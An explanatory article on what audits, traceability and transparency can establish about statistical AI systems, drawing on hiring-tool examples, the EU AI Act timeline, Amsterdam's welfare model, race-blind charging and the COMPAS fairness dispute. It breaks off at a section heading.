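# Audits, traceability and transparency for statistical AI systems: what each can and cannot establish

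## Data bias, opacity and the three policy instruments

Laws and company policies mainly use audits, traceability and transparency to try to deal with AI systems that may treat people unfairly and that outsiders cannot easily understand. Auditors check a system against a criterion. Traceability depends on keeping records of data, versions and decisions. Transparency means giving information to people outside the organisation that controls the system. Fields such as accounting, food safety and public administration used all three long before lawmakers applied them to software that helps decide who gets a loan, a benefit or a job interview.

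These policies respond to two problems: a system may learn from biased data, and it may be opaque. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official introduction to the EU's general law on AI, links the two with a hiring example: people often cannot find out why an AI system reached a decision, so they may struggle to tell whether it unfairly disadvantaged an applicant.

### How a hiring tool learns from past hiring

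A statistical AI system's behaviour comes from parameters (the adjustable numbers in a formula) fitted to data, not from hand-written rules. An employer can write a rule such as "reject anyone without a driving licence", and anybody can read and dispute it. A statistical tool is instead fitted to the employer's old files.

Suppose a software company has the files of 10,000 people who once applied to an employer. The company is the provider, meaning the organisation that develops the system or puts it on the market, and the employer is the deployer, the organisation that uses it on people. The provider's engineers turn each CV into a row of numbers *x*₁, *x*₂, … *x*ₖ: years of experience, months out of work, whether a certain word appears. To each row they add a label *y*, which is 1 if the employer hired the person and 0 if not. A simple tool then gives each applicant a score between 0 and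 1:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*x*ₖ))

The weights *w* and the constant *b* are the parameters, and they start with arbitrary values. The fitting program scores every past applicant and calculates a penalty for each, −ln *p* if the employer hired the person and −ln(1 − *p*) if not. A rejected applicant with a score of 0.8 adds 1.61 to the total, while a score of 0.2 would add only 0.22. The program shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the total, scores everyone again, and repeats this until the total stops falling. The formula can then score new applicants, and the recruiter sees them sorted by score.

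A provider may also build such a tool on a large language model that its makers have already trained on an enormous body of text. This adds data the employer has never seen and billions more parameters.

Nothing in this procedure refers to merit. The program only brings the scores closer to the labels, whatever the labels happen to record.

### Biased data

Data bias is a systematic gap between the training data and what the system is supposed to learn. The gap can lie in who is sampled, what is measured or which past decisions the system copies.

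The first source of bias is sampling. Suppose the labels accurately record who did well in the job, and 1,000 people in the files had a career gap. Of these, 950 belong to group A, and 30% of them did well. The other 50 belong to group B, mostly parents returning from leave, and 60% of them did well. A tool that looks only at the career gap gives all 1,000 people the same estimate, (285 + 30) / 1,000, or 31.5%. This is 1.5 percentage points too high for group A and 28.5 too low for group B. Ten times as many files in the same proportions would give the same estimate. The engineers could let the tool treat the groups separately, but discrimination law often forbids this, and the tool would have to estimate group B's rate from 50 people, with a standard error of about 7 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for group A.

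The second kind of bias comes from the label. The employer wants people who will do good work, but its files do not contain "good work". They contain a manager's rating after the first year, say. Suppose 60% of the people in each group do the job well, and managers write "good" for 90% of the strong workers in group A but only 70% of those in group B, and for nobody else. The files then show success rates of 54% and 42%. The engineers can sample both groups perfectly and the tool will still learn a 12-point difference in ability that does not exist. (The files also have no ratings at all for the people whom the employer turned away, so the tool never learns how they would have done.)

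In the third case, the label is the old hiring decision. If recruiters used to hire 30% of qualified applicants from group A and 15% of equally qualified applicants from group B, a well-fitted tool will reproduce that preference. Deleting the column that records the group does not reliably help, because colleges, postcodes and hobbies carry much of the same information. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruiting tool of this sort. Amazon had trained it on ten years of CVs, mostly from men, and it marked down CVs containing the word "women's".

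These kinds of bias overlap, since a past hiring decision is also a poor measure of merit, but they call for different remedies. More files from group B will help with the first kind, but with the other two, more files of the same sort only reinforce the tool's error.

The usual quality check may not catch any of this. Engineers set aside some of the old files, let the tool score them and count how often its scores match the labels. When group B makes up a twentieth of the files, even large errors about it barely change the overall figure, so the engineers have to break the result down by group to see them. Bad labels are harder to detect because the files set aside contain them too, so a tool that copied the recruiters' prejudice perfectly would get a perfect score.

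The problem continues once the tool is in use, because the people it shortlists become next year's hires, who then become new training data. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, addresses this loop. It allows deployers of high-risk systems, in exceptional cases, to process sensitive personal data such as ethnicity to look for bias, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". Its ninth recital adds that harmful bias can result from what deployers do. An employer might use a tool fitted to sales jobs to fill engineering posts, and inspecting the original files would not reveal the problem.

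### Opacity

A system is opaque when outsiders, or its own makers, cannot tell why it gives the outputs it does. The sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three forms of opacity in a 2016 paper, *How the Machine "Thinks"*, and policy debates have relied on the distinction since.

One form of opacity is deliberate secrecy. The provider of the hiring tool keeps the formula to itself because competitors would copy it, or because applicants would stuff their CVs with the words it rewards. Another form comes from lack of expertise. Most people cannot read code or a table of weights, so the tool would stay opaque to them even if the provider published everything. The third comes from the model's scale and complexity. Burrell examined a spam filter and a neural network that recognises handwritten digits, and argued that methods which optimise over very many dimensions do not match the way people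 reason and explain things.

Complete and truthful disclosure can end secrecy, but by itself it does little about a lack of expertise. A rejected applicant who receives a file of model weights learns nothing from it, though the same file could be very useful to a regulator with trained staff or to an expert working for the applicant. When expertise is lacking, the choice of recipient matters as much as the content.

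Disclosure cannot remove the third form of opacity, because it also affects the provider's own engineers, who already have every weight. With 30 inputs, the simple formula above has 31 numbers, and a person could read through them to see how much each input counts. Adding a weight for every pair of inputs would bring in 435 more. A large language model has billions, and most of them have no meaning that anyone can state individually. An engineer can print them all and still be unable to say why a particular applicant came 212th. Burrell's examples were small by today's standards, so this form of opacity has probably grown since she wrote. A provider can avoid some of it by choosing a simpler model, though that model may be less accurate.

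People can know quite well what an opaque system does while having little idea why. For example, an employer can count how many women and men a hiring tool shortlists without understanding any of its weights.

### Checking, recording and disclosing

The three instruments answer different questions, and people often run them together under words like "accountability".

An audit is a systematic check of a system or organisation against a stated criterion, reported to someone who can act on it. Traceability is the ability to reconstruct from records where data came from, which version of the system ran and what it decided. Transparency is the release of information about a system to people outside the organisation that controls it.

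Audits, traceability and transparency can each exist without the other two. Suppose the employer pays a consultant to audit the tool by comparing its shortlisting of men and women over one month against a limit the board has set. The consultant reports to the board that the tool stayed within the limit. But the report is confidential, and nobody recorded which version of the tool ran that month or which files the provider fitted it to. When the provider updates the tool in the spring, the board can't tell whether the consultant's finding applies to the new version.

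Another employer might keep excellent records. Its staff can establish that version 3.2 of the tool ranked a particular applicant 212th on 4 March, and that the provider fitted this version to files from 2015 to 2024. But they have never compared the results for men and women, and they show the records to no one. If the tool discriminates, nobody has examined the evidence stored on the employer's server.

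Transparency alone can look responsible yet establish little. Suppose a provider publishes the code and all the weights of its hiring tool, but has discarded the training data and keeps no record of which employer runs which version, and no one has tested the tool. Outsiders with the right skills could now examine it, but they may not. An applicant could not use the published files to find out what happened to an application submitted in March.

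### Where the instruments are law

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to obtain bias audits of automated hiring tools, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to undergo audits. The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is broader. It includes duties concerning training data and documentation, keeping logs, and informing people. The heaviest duties apply to uses that the Act classes as high-risk, and the European Commission gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example.

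Under the Act, the provider of a hiring tool assesses for itself whether the tool conforms to the rules before selling it, without an outside auditor. Among the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, assessment by an independent body currently applies only to biometric systems, according to recital 43 of the amending regulation.

That regulation, dated 8 July 2026 and in force since 27 July, also changed the timetable:

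| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans on certain practices, such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act, including the transparency duties in Article 50 |
| 2 December 2026 | The duty to mark AI-generated content, for generators already on the market before August; new bans on AI systems that generate intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
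| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses listed in Annex III, including hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices |

The AI Act's transparency duties took effect on time. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a law firm's briefing, stresses that the delay for high-risk systems did not affect them, and EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the Commission and national authorities began enforcement on 2 August. These duties do little for people ranked by a hiring tool. Article 50 mainly requires that people know when they are dealing with a chatbot and when AI has made or altered content. It covers a chatbot that interviews applicants, but generally not software that sorts their CVs in the background, which will be covered only once the high-risk rules apply.

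Those rules would have applied to hiring tools from 2 August 2026, so the delay is sixteen months, though it may be much longer for some tools. Under the amended Article 111, a high-risk system already on the market before the rules apply is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Recital 39 clarifies that the relevant date is when the first unit went on the market. A provider that lawfully sells its first copy in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same model to private employers for years without meeting the new requirements. Where public authorities are the intended users, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The recital does not mention retraining, so it is unclear whether refitting the same formula to fresh hiring data changes the "design", even though it could alter every ranking.

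Recital 40 attributes the delay to late standards and the slow creation of national authorities. The standards matter because a provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act, once the standard's reference has been published in the EU's Official Journal. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service last updated on 21 October 2026, the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, in May 2023 to deliver the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025.

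As of that October update, one standard had been published and the rest were still in development. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that it took legal effect on 14 October, when the Official Journal carried the reference. EN 18286 covers the quality management systems of AI providers, meaning their internal procedures. It is useful, but providers still have no officially recognised method for examining ten thousand old CVs for bias.

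Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, dismisses the amendments as more cosmetic than real and says that Brussels only gave itself more time. She argues that the Act asks too much of high-risk systems. "Only" seems too strong, because the same regulation also widened the permission to use sensitive data for finding bias. But she has a point about hiring tools, for which the main change is the date. The extra time will help if the missing standards arrive before December 2027, but the public can see little of their progress. The EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, raised this issue with the Commission on 27 November 2026 (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

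## What an audit is and what a passed audit rests on

The term "audit" does not define what the auditor checks or what counts as a pass. Until the missing European standards are published, whoever orders an audit of a hiring tool has to decide both.

An audit is a systematic check against a criterion. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, also requires the process to be independent and the judgement to rest on evidence. (The European Union Agency for Railways' glossary entry *Audit* reproduces ISO's full definition.) An audit has five parts: an object, a criterion, an auditor, evidence and a recipient of the result.

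When the consultant compared one month's shortlisting of men and women for an employer, the object of the audit was the tool as the employer used it that month. The criterion was the board's limit, the evidence was the month's shortlists, and the recipient was the board. Changing any of these parts gives a different audit. For instance, an audit of only the provider's formula would not have covered recruiters who stop reading after the tenth name.

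Published AI audits often leave some of these parts open. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviewed 58 documents on audits that cover the system around a model as well as the model itself. Fewer than half used the word "auditor", and most of those did not specify what position or qualifications the auditor should have. Some also presented a measurement of the model as a finding about the system. For example, one team claimed to audit whole systems for classifying melanoma but measured only the models' scores. The searches date from November 2024, so practice may have improved since.

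### Evaluations, impact assessments, certificates and monitoring

Several other activities resemble audits, and companies sometimes use the names interchangeably.

A provider that runs its hiring tool on 5,000 old CVs and reports 91% agreement with the recruiters has carried out a benchmark evaluation, but nobody has said whether 91% is enough. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for any measurement of a system's properties and "verification" for confirming a particular claim. An auditor may do both, but the purpose of an audit is to assure other people that the information is accurate or that the system meets a standard.

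An impact assessment is an attempt to work out whom a system might harm. It mostly comes earlier than an audit, when people can still change or abandon the plan. Canadian federal agencies, for example, have to complete a questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into production, according to the German Marshall Fund's 2022 policy paper *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*.

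Certification is a formal statement that an audited organisation or product meets a standard. In AI, the certificate often covers the organisation. The standard ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how organisations manage AI, and ISO (2025) has since added rules for the bodies that certify them. A provider with this certificate has satisfied an auditor about its procedures for handling risks and data quality, but the auditor need not have found out how often a particular tool rejects women. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* similarly distinguishes such standards, which focus on organisational practices, from the EU AI Act, which targets individual systems.

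Continuous monitoring can be as simple as a program that calculates shortlisting rates every night and sends an alert when they shift. It detects changes quickly, but someone still has to find out why the rates moved and whether the change matters. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend automated monitoring for things that change fast, such as a model's behaviour, and periodic deep audits for those that change slowly, such as a company's governance.

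### Who audits, and what they look at

People commonly divide audits into internal and external ones, but the boundary is unclear. ISO defines an internal audit as one that an organisation conducts on itself or that an outsider conducts on its behalf, and its *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) call this a first-party audit. In a second-party audit, a customer examines a supplier, as when an employer checks its provider's tool. Third-party audits include certification audits and legally required ones.

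The German Marshall Fund paper uses the same terms differently. It calls an audit second-party if the company contracts the auditor, and third-party if the auditor comes entirely from outside. If a provider pays a consultant to examine its tool, the audit could be internal under one scheme and external under the other. The paper gives the example of HireVue, which sells AI hiring software and advertised that its product had passed a civil rights audit. Critics questioned the auditors' independence and the audit's scope, and anyone who wanted to read the result had to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

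Internal auditors usually have better access and can get a problem fixed before launch, but their employer has an interest in launching. Diakopoulos (2026) argues in *Auditing AI Behavior* that the value of an internal audit depends on the auditing unit's power and independence, and that a product team's check of its own work is better called an "evaluation".

An auditor's independence from the company may not be enough now that auditors use AI. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) points out that AI testers from the same model family as the system under test share its blind spots. It proposes grading an audit on who conducts it, what technology it runs on and what evidence it uses. The AI Act's choice between self-assessment and an outside body and New York City's definition of an independent auditor both address only the first of these.

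What a passed audit shows also depends on whether the auditors examined behaviour or paperwork. They might feed CVs to the tool and count who gets through, or they might read the provider's bias policy, check that a manager signed off each release and interview staff. A company can have good paperwork and still behave badly. The German Marshall Fund paper describes a privacy assessment of Google, of the kind US regulators require in settlements, that suggested perfect compliance. In the same period, court rulings suggested that the company had broken federal wiretapping law.

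Still, audits of controls have one advantage over counting shortlisted CVs, which gives information only about the version that produced them. A procedure for testing every release, if staff really follow it, also gives some reason for confidence in the next version.

### From "it passed" to "it is fair"

Suppose an auditor has examined a hiring tool's behaviour and it has passed. To conclude that the tool does not treat people unfairly, an employer or applicant has to rely on six premises:

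1. The criterion captures the harm. A limit on the gap between men and women does not protect applicants with disabilities, for example.
2. The cases tested resemble those met in use. Tests on last year's applicants for sales jobs reveal little about next year's engineers.
3. There are enough of them. If a tool really shortlists 30% of a group and the auditor has 40 applicants from it, chance can easily put the observed rate anywhere between 16% and 44%. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, shows that standard fairness scores often raise false alarms about small groups for this reason.
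4. The auditor gets the answers users get. A provider could send the auditor's requests to a more careful version of the tool.
5. The system has not changed since. Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks.
6. Someone acts on a bad result. Applicants often hear only that an employer audits its tool, and this should reassure them only if a tool that failed would no longer be in use.

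Someone who is 90% sure of each of the first five premises should be only 59% sure that all five hold, if their doubts about each are independent. If any of the five is false, the tool may still be fair, but passing the audit is no longer a good reason to think so.

### Whether the criterion captures the harm: race-blind charging

A California law passed in 2022 requires prosecutors to make an initial decision about charging a suspect without seeing explicit mentions of race or ethnicity, people's names, or skin colour in the police report. This is meant to keep racial bias out of the decision.

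In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) tested bc2, a program that removes these details using a large language model. California prosecutors used it for at least 119,030 cases in 2025. The researchers had built bc2 themselves, so this was closer to an internal audit than an external one. They tested whether the program follows the rule and, separately, whether following the rule hides race.

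To test compliance, the researchers collected 4,879 police reports from 42 US states through public records requests and selected 1,067 that were reasonably long and that officials had not already censored. After bc2 processed these, a more capable language model searched them for anything bc2 had missed. Both models came from OpenAI and might have missed the same things, so the researchers corrected the second model's judgements statistically, using 103 reports that a person had also checked. One missed name counted as a failure, even in a 10,000-word report.

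By this strict standard, bc2 complied with the rule in 96.7% of reports. The true figure may be slightly lower, because the researchers used the same reports to find and fix the program's errors. But an auditor who checked only for compliance with the legal rule would have found few problems.

To test whether race was still visible after redaction, the researchers used 1,445 reports that gave the race of a single arrested person. A language model rated how strongly clues in each report, such as places, clothing, way of speaking and employment, suggested that the person was not White. The researchers then fitted a formula to predict race from these ratings, first with all the clues and then again without the ones that redaction would remove. Their results therefore describe perfect redaction and don't account for bc2's occasional mistakes.

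They measured success by pairing a White person with a non-White person from the same county and checking how often the formula gave the non-White person the higher probability of being non-White. Guessing would succeed half the time.

| Information left in the report | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Everything | 82.1% |
| What remains after California's rule | 70.2% |
| What remains after bc2, which also removes locations and more physical details | 62.7% |
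| Only basics, such as the county and the alleged offence | 52.9% |

Prosecutors have to know the basics, so redaction could lower the figure by at most 29.2 percentage points. Perfect compliance with the rule would lower it by 11.9 points, about two fifths of that maximum. The additional details that bc2 removes account for another 7.5 points, or 43% of the remaining 17.3. The exact shares are uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for California's rule runs from 65.9% to 72.6%, but even its lower end is above the whole range for the basics alone.

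A language model may be better or worse than an experienced prosecutor at guessing race from such clues. A more basic difficulty is that hiding race is only a means to fair charging decisions. Walia and colleagues note that where most arrested people come from a disadvantaged group, a prosecutor may assume that every anonymous suspect does too. Contra Costa County also referred 17,933 cases for race-blind review, but in 1,295 of them prosecutors could not do one because they already knew about the case or had seen identifying details. The researchers have completed a randomised trial on whether the procedure changes charging decisions, but the study does not include the trial's results.

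An employer's software could likewise pass an audit against a rule that recruiters must not see applicants' names or gender, and still show recruiters the colleges and hobbies that reveal an applicant's identity or gender.

### Whether the tested cases resemble real ones: Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam did far more than most organisations to make a statistical system fair before using it. In 2019 the city started designing Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for investigation. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, later obtained the model and detailed test results, and examined them with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*.

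The city fitted the model to 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and any earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, so the city wanted to spread the burden of mistaken investigations evenly. Its criterion was the share of all applicants in a group whom the model flagged wrongly. (Other measures can give a different verdict on the same model.)

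The first version wrongly flagged 17.7% of applicants without Dutch nationality and 13.7% of those with it, and it was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag non-Western nationals as Western ones. The city discovered this by running the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and having experts check the flagged cases. This had no consequences for the applicants.

Its engineers then reweighted the training data. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to those of Western nationals and less to those of non-Western nationals. They did the reverse for cases that had not deserved investigation. After they refitted the model, the gap between the two groups almost disappeared in the city's tests. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the tests also suggested the model was 20% more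 accurate than caseworkers. The consultancy Deloitte and the city's data protection officer approved the project. The city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register stated that the model treated groups more equally than the existing procedure on almost all sensitive characteristics.

In the summer of 2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 new applications. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than other people. Both differences were the reverse of the original model's. The corrected model also sent more people for investigation, although the city had wanted fewer, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications with real problems.

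The training cases differed from those in the pilot. More than half of them had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports thinks this is probably why the model flagged too many applicants. The city could have fixed that by raising the threshold. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

Chance may have contributed to the reversal. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of everyone, roughly as in the earlier figures. A 22% relative difference between women and men would then be about 3 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.8, and a gap at least that large would appear by chance about one time in ten. The share of applicants wrongly flagged in the pilot was probably higher, which makes chance a less convincing explanation. But the pilot alone cannot show how much of the reversal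 came from unrepresentative test cases and how much from having too few of them.

The evidence has other gaps. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so its staff ran the journalists' tests and returned totals. The journalists also could not reproduce the city's split of the data into training and test cases. Accounts differ on whether caseworkers reviewed the same applications during the pilot. The Pulitzer Center article says they did, while Lighthouse Reports says the model had replaced them, so the city could not compare the model with caseworkers.

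The criterion also did not cover parental status. Lighthouse Reports found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag parents and that the reweighting had made this worse. The city told the journalists that its bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children.

Amsterdam discovered the reversed bias because it kept measuring after the model had passed. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, acted on the result by stopping the pilot in November 2023. The city went back to its caseworkers, who were also more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, according to the city's own analysis.

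## What a measured disparity between groups shows

The share of applicants wrongly flagged, as measured in Amsterdam, is one of several ways to compare groups. Audits of hiring tools usually start with simpler measures, which count who gets through without considering whether those decisions were mistaken.

### Comparing selection rates

The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants to whom the system gives the favourable outcome. Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply for jobs, and a tool shortlists 500 and 400 of them. The selection rates are 50% and 40%. Auditors summarise the difference in two ways:

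- The demographic parity gap is one group's rate minus the other's: 50% − 40% = 10 percentage points.
- The impact ratio is a group's rate divided by the highest rate of any group: 40% / 50% = 0.80.

The difference between two groups' selection rates and the ratio of those rates, called the impact ratio, can leave different impressions. Rates of 2% and 1% are only one percentage point apart, but the impact ratio is 0.50. The ratio also makes a disparity look milder when most people are accepted. If a tool accepts 90% of group A and 75% of group B, the impact ratio is 0.83, yet the tool rejects people from group B two and a half times as often.

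Under the four-fifths rule, US enforcement agencies generally treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring procedure disadvantages a group. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) note that the rule is not the legal standard for discrimination, and that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission itself has called it "merely a rule of thumb". An impact ratio above or below 0.8 therefore does not establish whether a procedure is discriminatory.

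Many tools produce scores and leave the cutoff to the employer. For these, New York City's audit rules compare the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. But few employers shortlist half of their applicants. Suppose groups A and B each have 500 applicants, and 250 in each score above the median, giving a ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the top 50, with 35 from group A and 15 from group B, the selection rates are 7% and 3%, and the ratio falls to 0.43. Gerchick and colleagues recommend measuring disparities across the range of scores for this reason.

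### Pooled data

New York's rules also let an auditor combine data from several employers that use the same tool. Suppose a bank and a supermarket do, and each has 500 applicants from each group:

| | Selected from A | Selected from B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 250 (50%) | 275 (55%) | 0.91, with A the less selected group |
| Supermarket | 250 (50%) | 175 (35%) | 0.70, with B the less selected group |
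| Both together | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 450 of 1,000 (45%) | 0.90, with B the less selected group |

The supermarket can truthfully publish an audit with a ratio of 0.90, although its own ratio is far below four fifths, because the bank's results compensate for it. This does not help people applying to the supermarket.

### Applicants of unknown group

Applicants often decline to state their race or sex, and such gaps are common in New York's published audits. An auditor can calculate how much the missing data might change the measured disparity.

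Suppose a group has *n* known members, of whom the tool selected *k*, and another *u* applicants are of unknown group. If *m* of these really belong to the group and the tool selected *s* of them, the true selection rate is (*k* + *s*) / (*n* + *m*). It is lowest when all the unknown applicants belong to the group and the tool rejected every one, and highest when they all belong to it and the tool selected every one:

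*k* / (*n* + *u*) ≤ true rate ≤ (*k* + *u*) / (*n* + *u*)

Suppose 450 of a group's 1,000 known members were selected, and the group membership of another 200 applicants is unknown. The group's selection rate could be as low as 450 / 1,200 = 37.5%, if all 200 are members and none were selected, or as high as 650 / 1,200 = 54.2%, if all 200 are members and all were selected. If the top group's rate is 50%, the impact ratio is between 0.75 and 1.08. So although the reported ratio is 0.90, the true ratio could breach the four-fifths rule, or the group could have a higher selection rate than the supposed top group.

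Gerchick and colleagues use these bounds but concede that the unknown applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. If only half of them do, the range shrinks to between 0.82 and 1.00. The bounds also hold the top group's rate fixed, which can make the range too narrow. Suppose the employer knows, as it normally would, that its tool selected 90 of the 200 unknown applicants. With the top rate still at 50%, the range narrows to between 0.81 and 0.99, which appears safe. But the 90 could raise the top group's rate. If that group also has 1,000 known members and all 90 belong to it, while the 110 rejected applicants belong to the other group, the rates are 54.1% and 40.5% and the ratio is back at 0.75.

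### Chance

Even complete data from one employer covers a limited number of people. Those figures describe exactly what happened to them, but an auditor usually wants to know how the tool would treat similar applicants. The standard error of the gap between two selection rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, in groups of *n*₁ and *n*₂ people, is

√[ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂ ]

If a tool selects 50 of 100 people in group A and 40 of 100 in group B, the standard error of the difference between the two rates is 7 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from about −4 to 24 points. With 1,000 people per group and the same rates, it runs from about 6 to 14 points. The impact ratio is 0.80 in both cases, but only the larger audit gives good reason to think that the tool favours group A.

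The four-fifths rule ignores sample size. With 100 people per group, a tool that gives every applicant a 50% chance of being shortlisted would still produce a ratio of selection rates below 0.8 about 12% of the time. If the chance is 10%, this happens more than half the time. But with 100,000 people per group and selection rates of 50% for group A and 41% for group B, the ratio is 0.82 and the tool passes, though chance could hardly explain the gap and 9,000 fewer people from group B are shortlisted.

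Ferrara proposes replacing fixed thresholds with statistical tests suited to the size of the group, including Bayesian methods for small groups. He also defines a "no-power zone", where there are too few people to detect a disparity of a given size. For example, with selection rates near 50% and 20 people per group, the gap would have to be about 31 percentage points for a 95% interval to exclude zero. An auditor who finds no significant gap in this zone has learned very little, and reporting that the tool passed would be misleading.

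### Counting mistakes

Selection rates do not show whether the tool chose the right people. To measure that, an auditor has to know who would have done the job well, which employers usually learn only about those they hire. Suppose that the auditor somehow knows it for all 2,000 applicants:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would do the job well | 500 | 400 |
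| Shortlisted, would do well | 300 | 240 |
| Shortlisted, would not | 200 | 160 |
| Rejected, would have done well | 200 | 160 |
| Rejected, would not have | 300 | 440 |

The base rate is the share of a group that would do well, here 50% and 40%. The usual measures of error then divide the same counts in different ways:

- The true positive rate is the share of capable applicants whom the tool shortlists: 300 / 500 and 240 / 400, or 60% in both groups. The false negative rate is the remaining 40%.
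- The false positive rate is the share of unsuitable applicants whom the tool shortlists: 200 / 500 and 160 / 600, or 40% and 27%.
- Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of shortlisted people who would do well: 300 / 500 and 240 / 400, again 60% in both groups.

A tool has error rate balance if its true and false positive rates are the same in every group, and predictive parity if its precision is the same in every group. This tool has predictive parity but not error rate balance. Amsterdam's measure, which divides the number of false positives in a group by the number of people in that group, would give 20% and 16%.

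A score is calibrated within groups if the same score means the same probability in each group. For example, 70% of the people who score 0.7 do well, whichever group they belong to. Calibration does not guarantee equal precision. If most of group A's shortlisted people score 0.9 and most of group B's score 0.6, precision will differ even though the scores are calibrated in both groups.

### The COMPAS dispute

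A public argument in 2016 over the COMPAS program was largely about these measures. US courts use COMPAS, made by Northpointe (now equivant), to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. It gives scores from 1 to 10. The investigative newsroom ProPublica obtained the scores of people in Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014 and compared them with what happened over the next two years.

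Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016), in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, found that COMPAS's predictions were about equally accurate for White defendants (59%) and Black defendants (63%), but that its errors were very different. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of White defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of White defendants as low risk. A false positive here is a high score for someone who does not reoffend, and that person may lose their freedom as a result. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black people.

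Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" this conclusion. The company argued that a high score should mean the same thing for everyone, and that the precision of its scores was about equal for both races. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, a separate group of critics, found the scores well calibrated. ProPublica had counted every score above 4 as high, and some people thought this cutoff was too low. Chouldechova (2017) raised it to 7 in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* and still found a substantial imbalance in error rates.

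Both sides' figures were roughly right. Chouldechova showed that when base rates differ between groups, a tool with equal precision for each group cannot also have equal error rates.

### Why equal precision and equal error rates conflict

Her result takes only a few lines of algebra. Take a group of *N* people with base rate *p*.

1. The number of true positives is TPR × *p* × *N*, where TPR is the true positive rate.
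2. Precision (PPV) is true positives divided by all positives, so false positives = true positives × (1 − PPV) / PPV.
3. The false positive rate (FPR) is false positives divided by the (1 − *p*) × *N* people who are not really positive.

Substituting the first line into the second, and the second into the third, gives

FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

Suppose precision and the true positive rate are both 0.6 in each group. With a base rate of 0.5, the false positive rate is 1 × 0.667 × 0.6 = 0.40. With a base rate of 0.4, it is 0.667 × 0.667 × 0.6 = 0.27. These are the rates in the table of 2,000 applicants, and no engineer could have made them equal without changing precision or the true positive rate. When both of those measures are the same across groups, the false positive rates can be equal only if the base rates are equal, the tool never makes a false positive, or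 it finds no suitable people at all.

In the Broward County data, Chouldechova found that 51% of Black and 39% of White defendants reoffended. For White defendants, precision was 0.591 and the true positive rate was 0.52, so the formula gives a false positive rate of 0.639 × 0.692 × 0.52 = 0.23, as observed. With the same precision and true positive rate but a base rate of 51%, it gives 0.37. The difference in base rates therefore forces a large gap in false positive rates, though a smaller one than ProPublica reported. The rest arises because COMPAS gave high scores to a larger share of the Black defendants who reoffended.

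*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in assembling the data had inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake also distorts the precision figures, but hardly affects the false positive and false negative rates at the centre of the dispute.

When base rates differ between groups, equal error rates generally produce unequal selection rates. A group's selection rate is TPR × *p* + FPR × (1 − *p*), where TPR is the true positive rate, FPR is the false positive rate and *p* is the group's base rate. A tool with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1 for every group selects 50% of a group with a base rate of 0.5 and 42% of one with a base rate of 0.4. A perfect tool would select 50% and 40%. Making a tool more accurate can therefore widen the demographic parity gap, even if its error rates stay equal across groups.

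### Replies to the conflict

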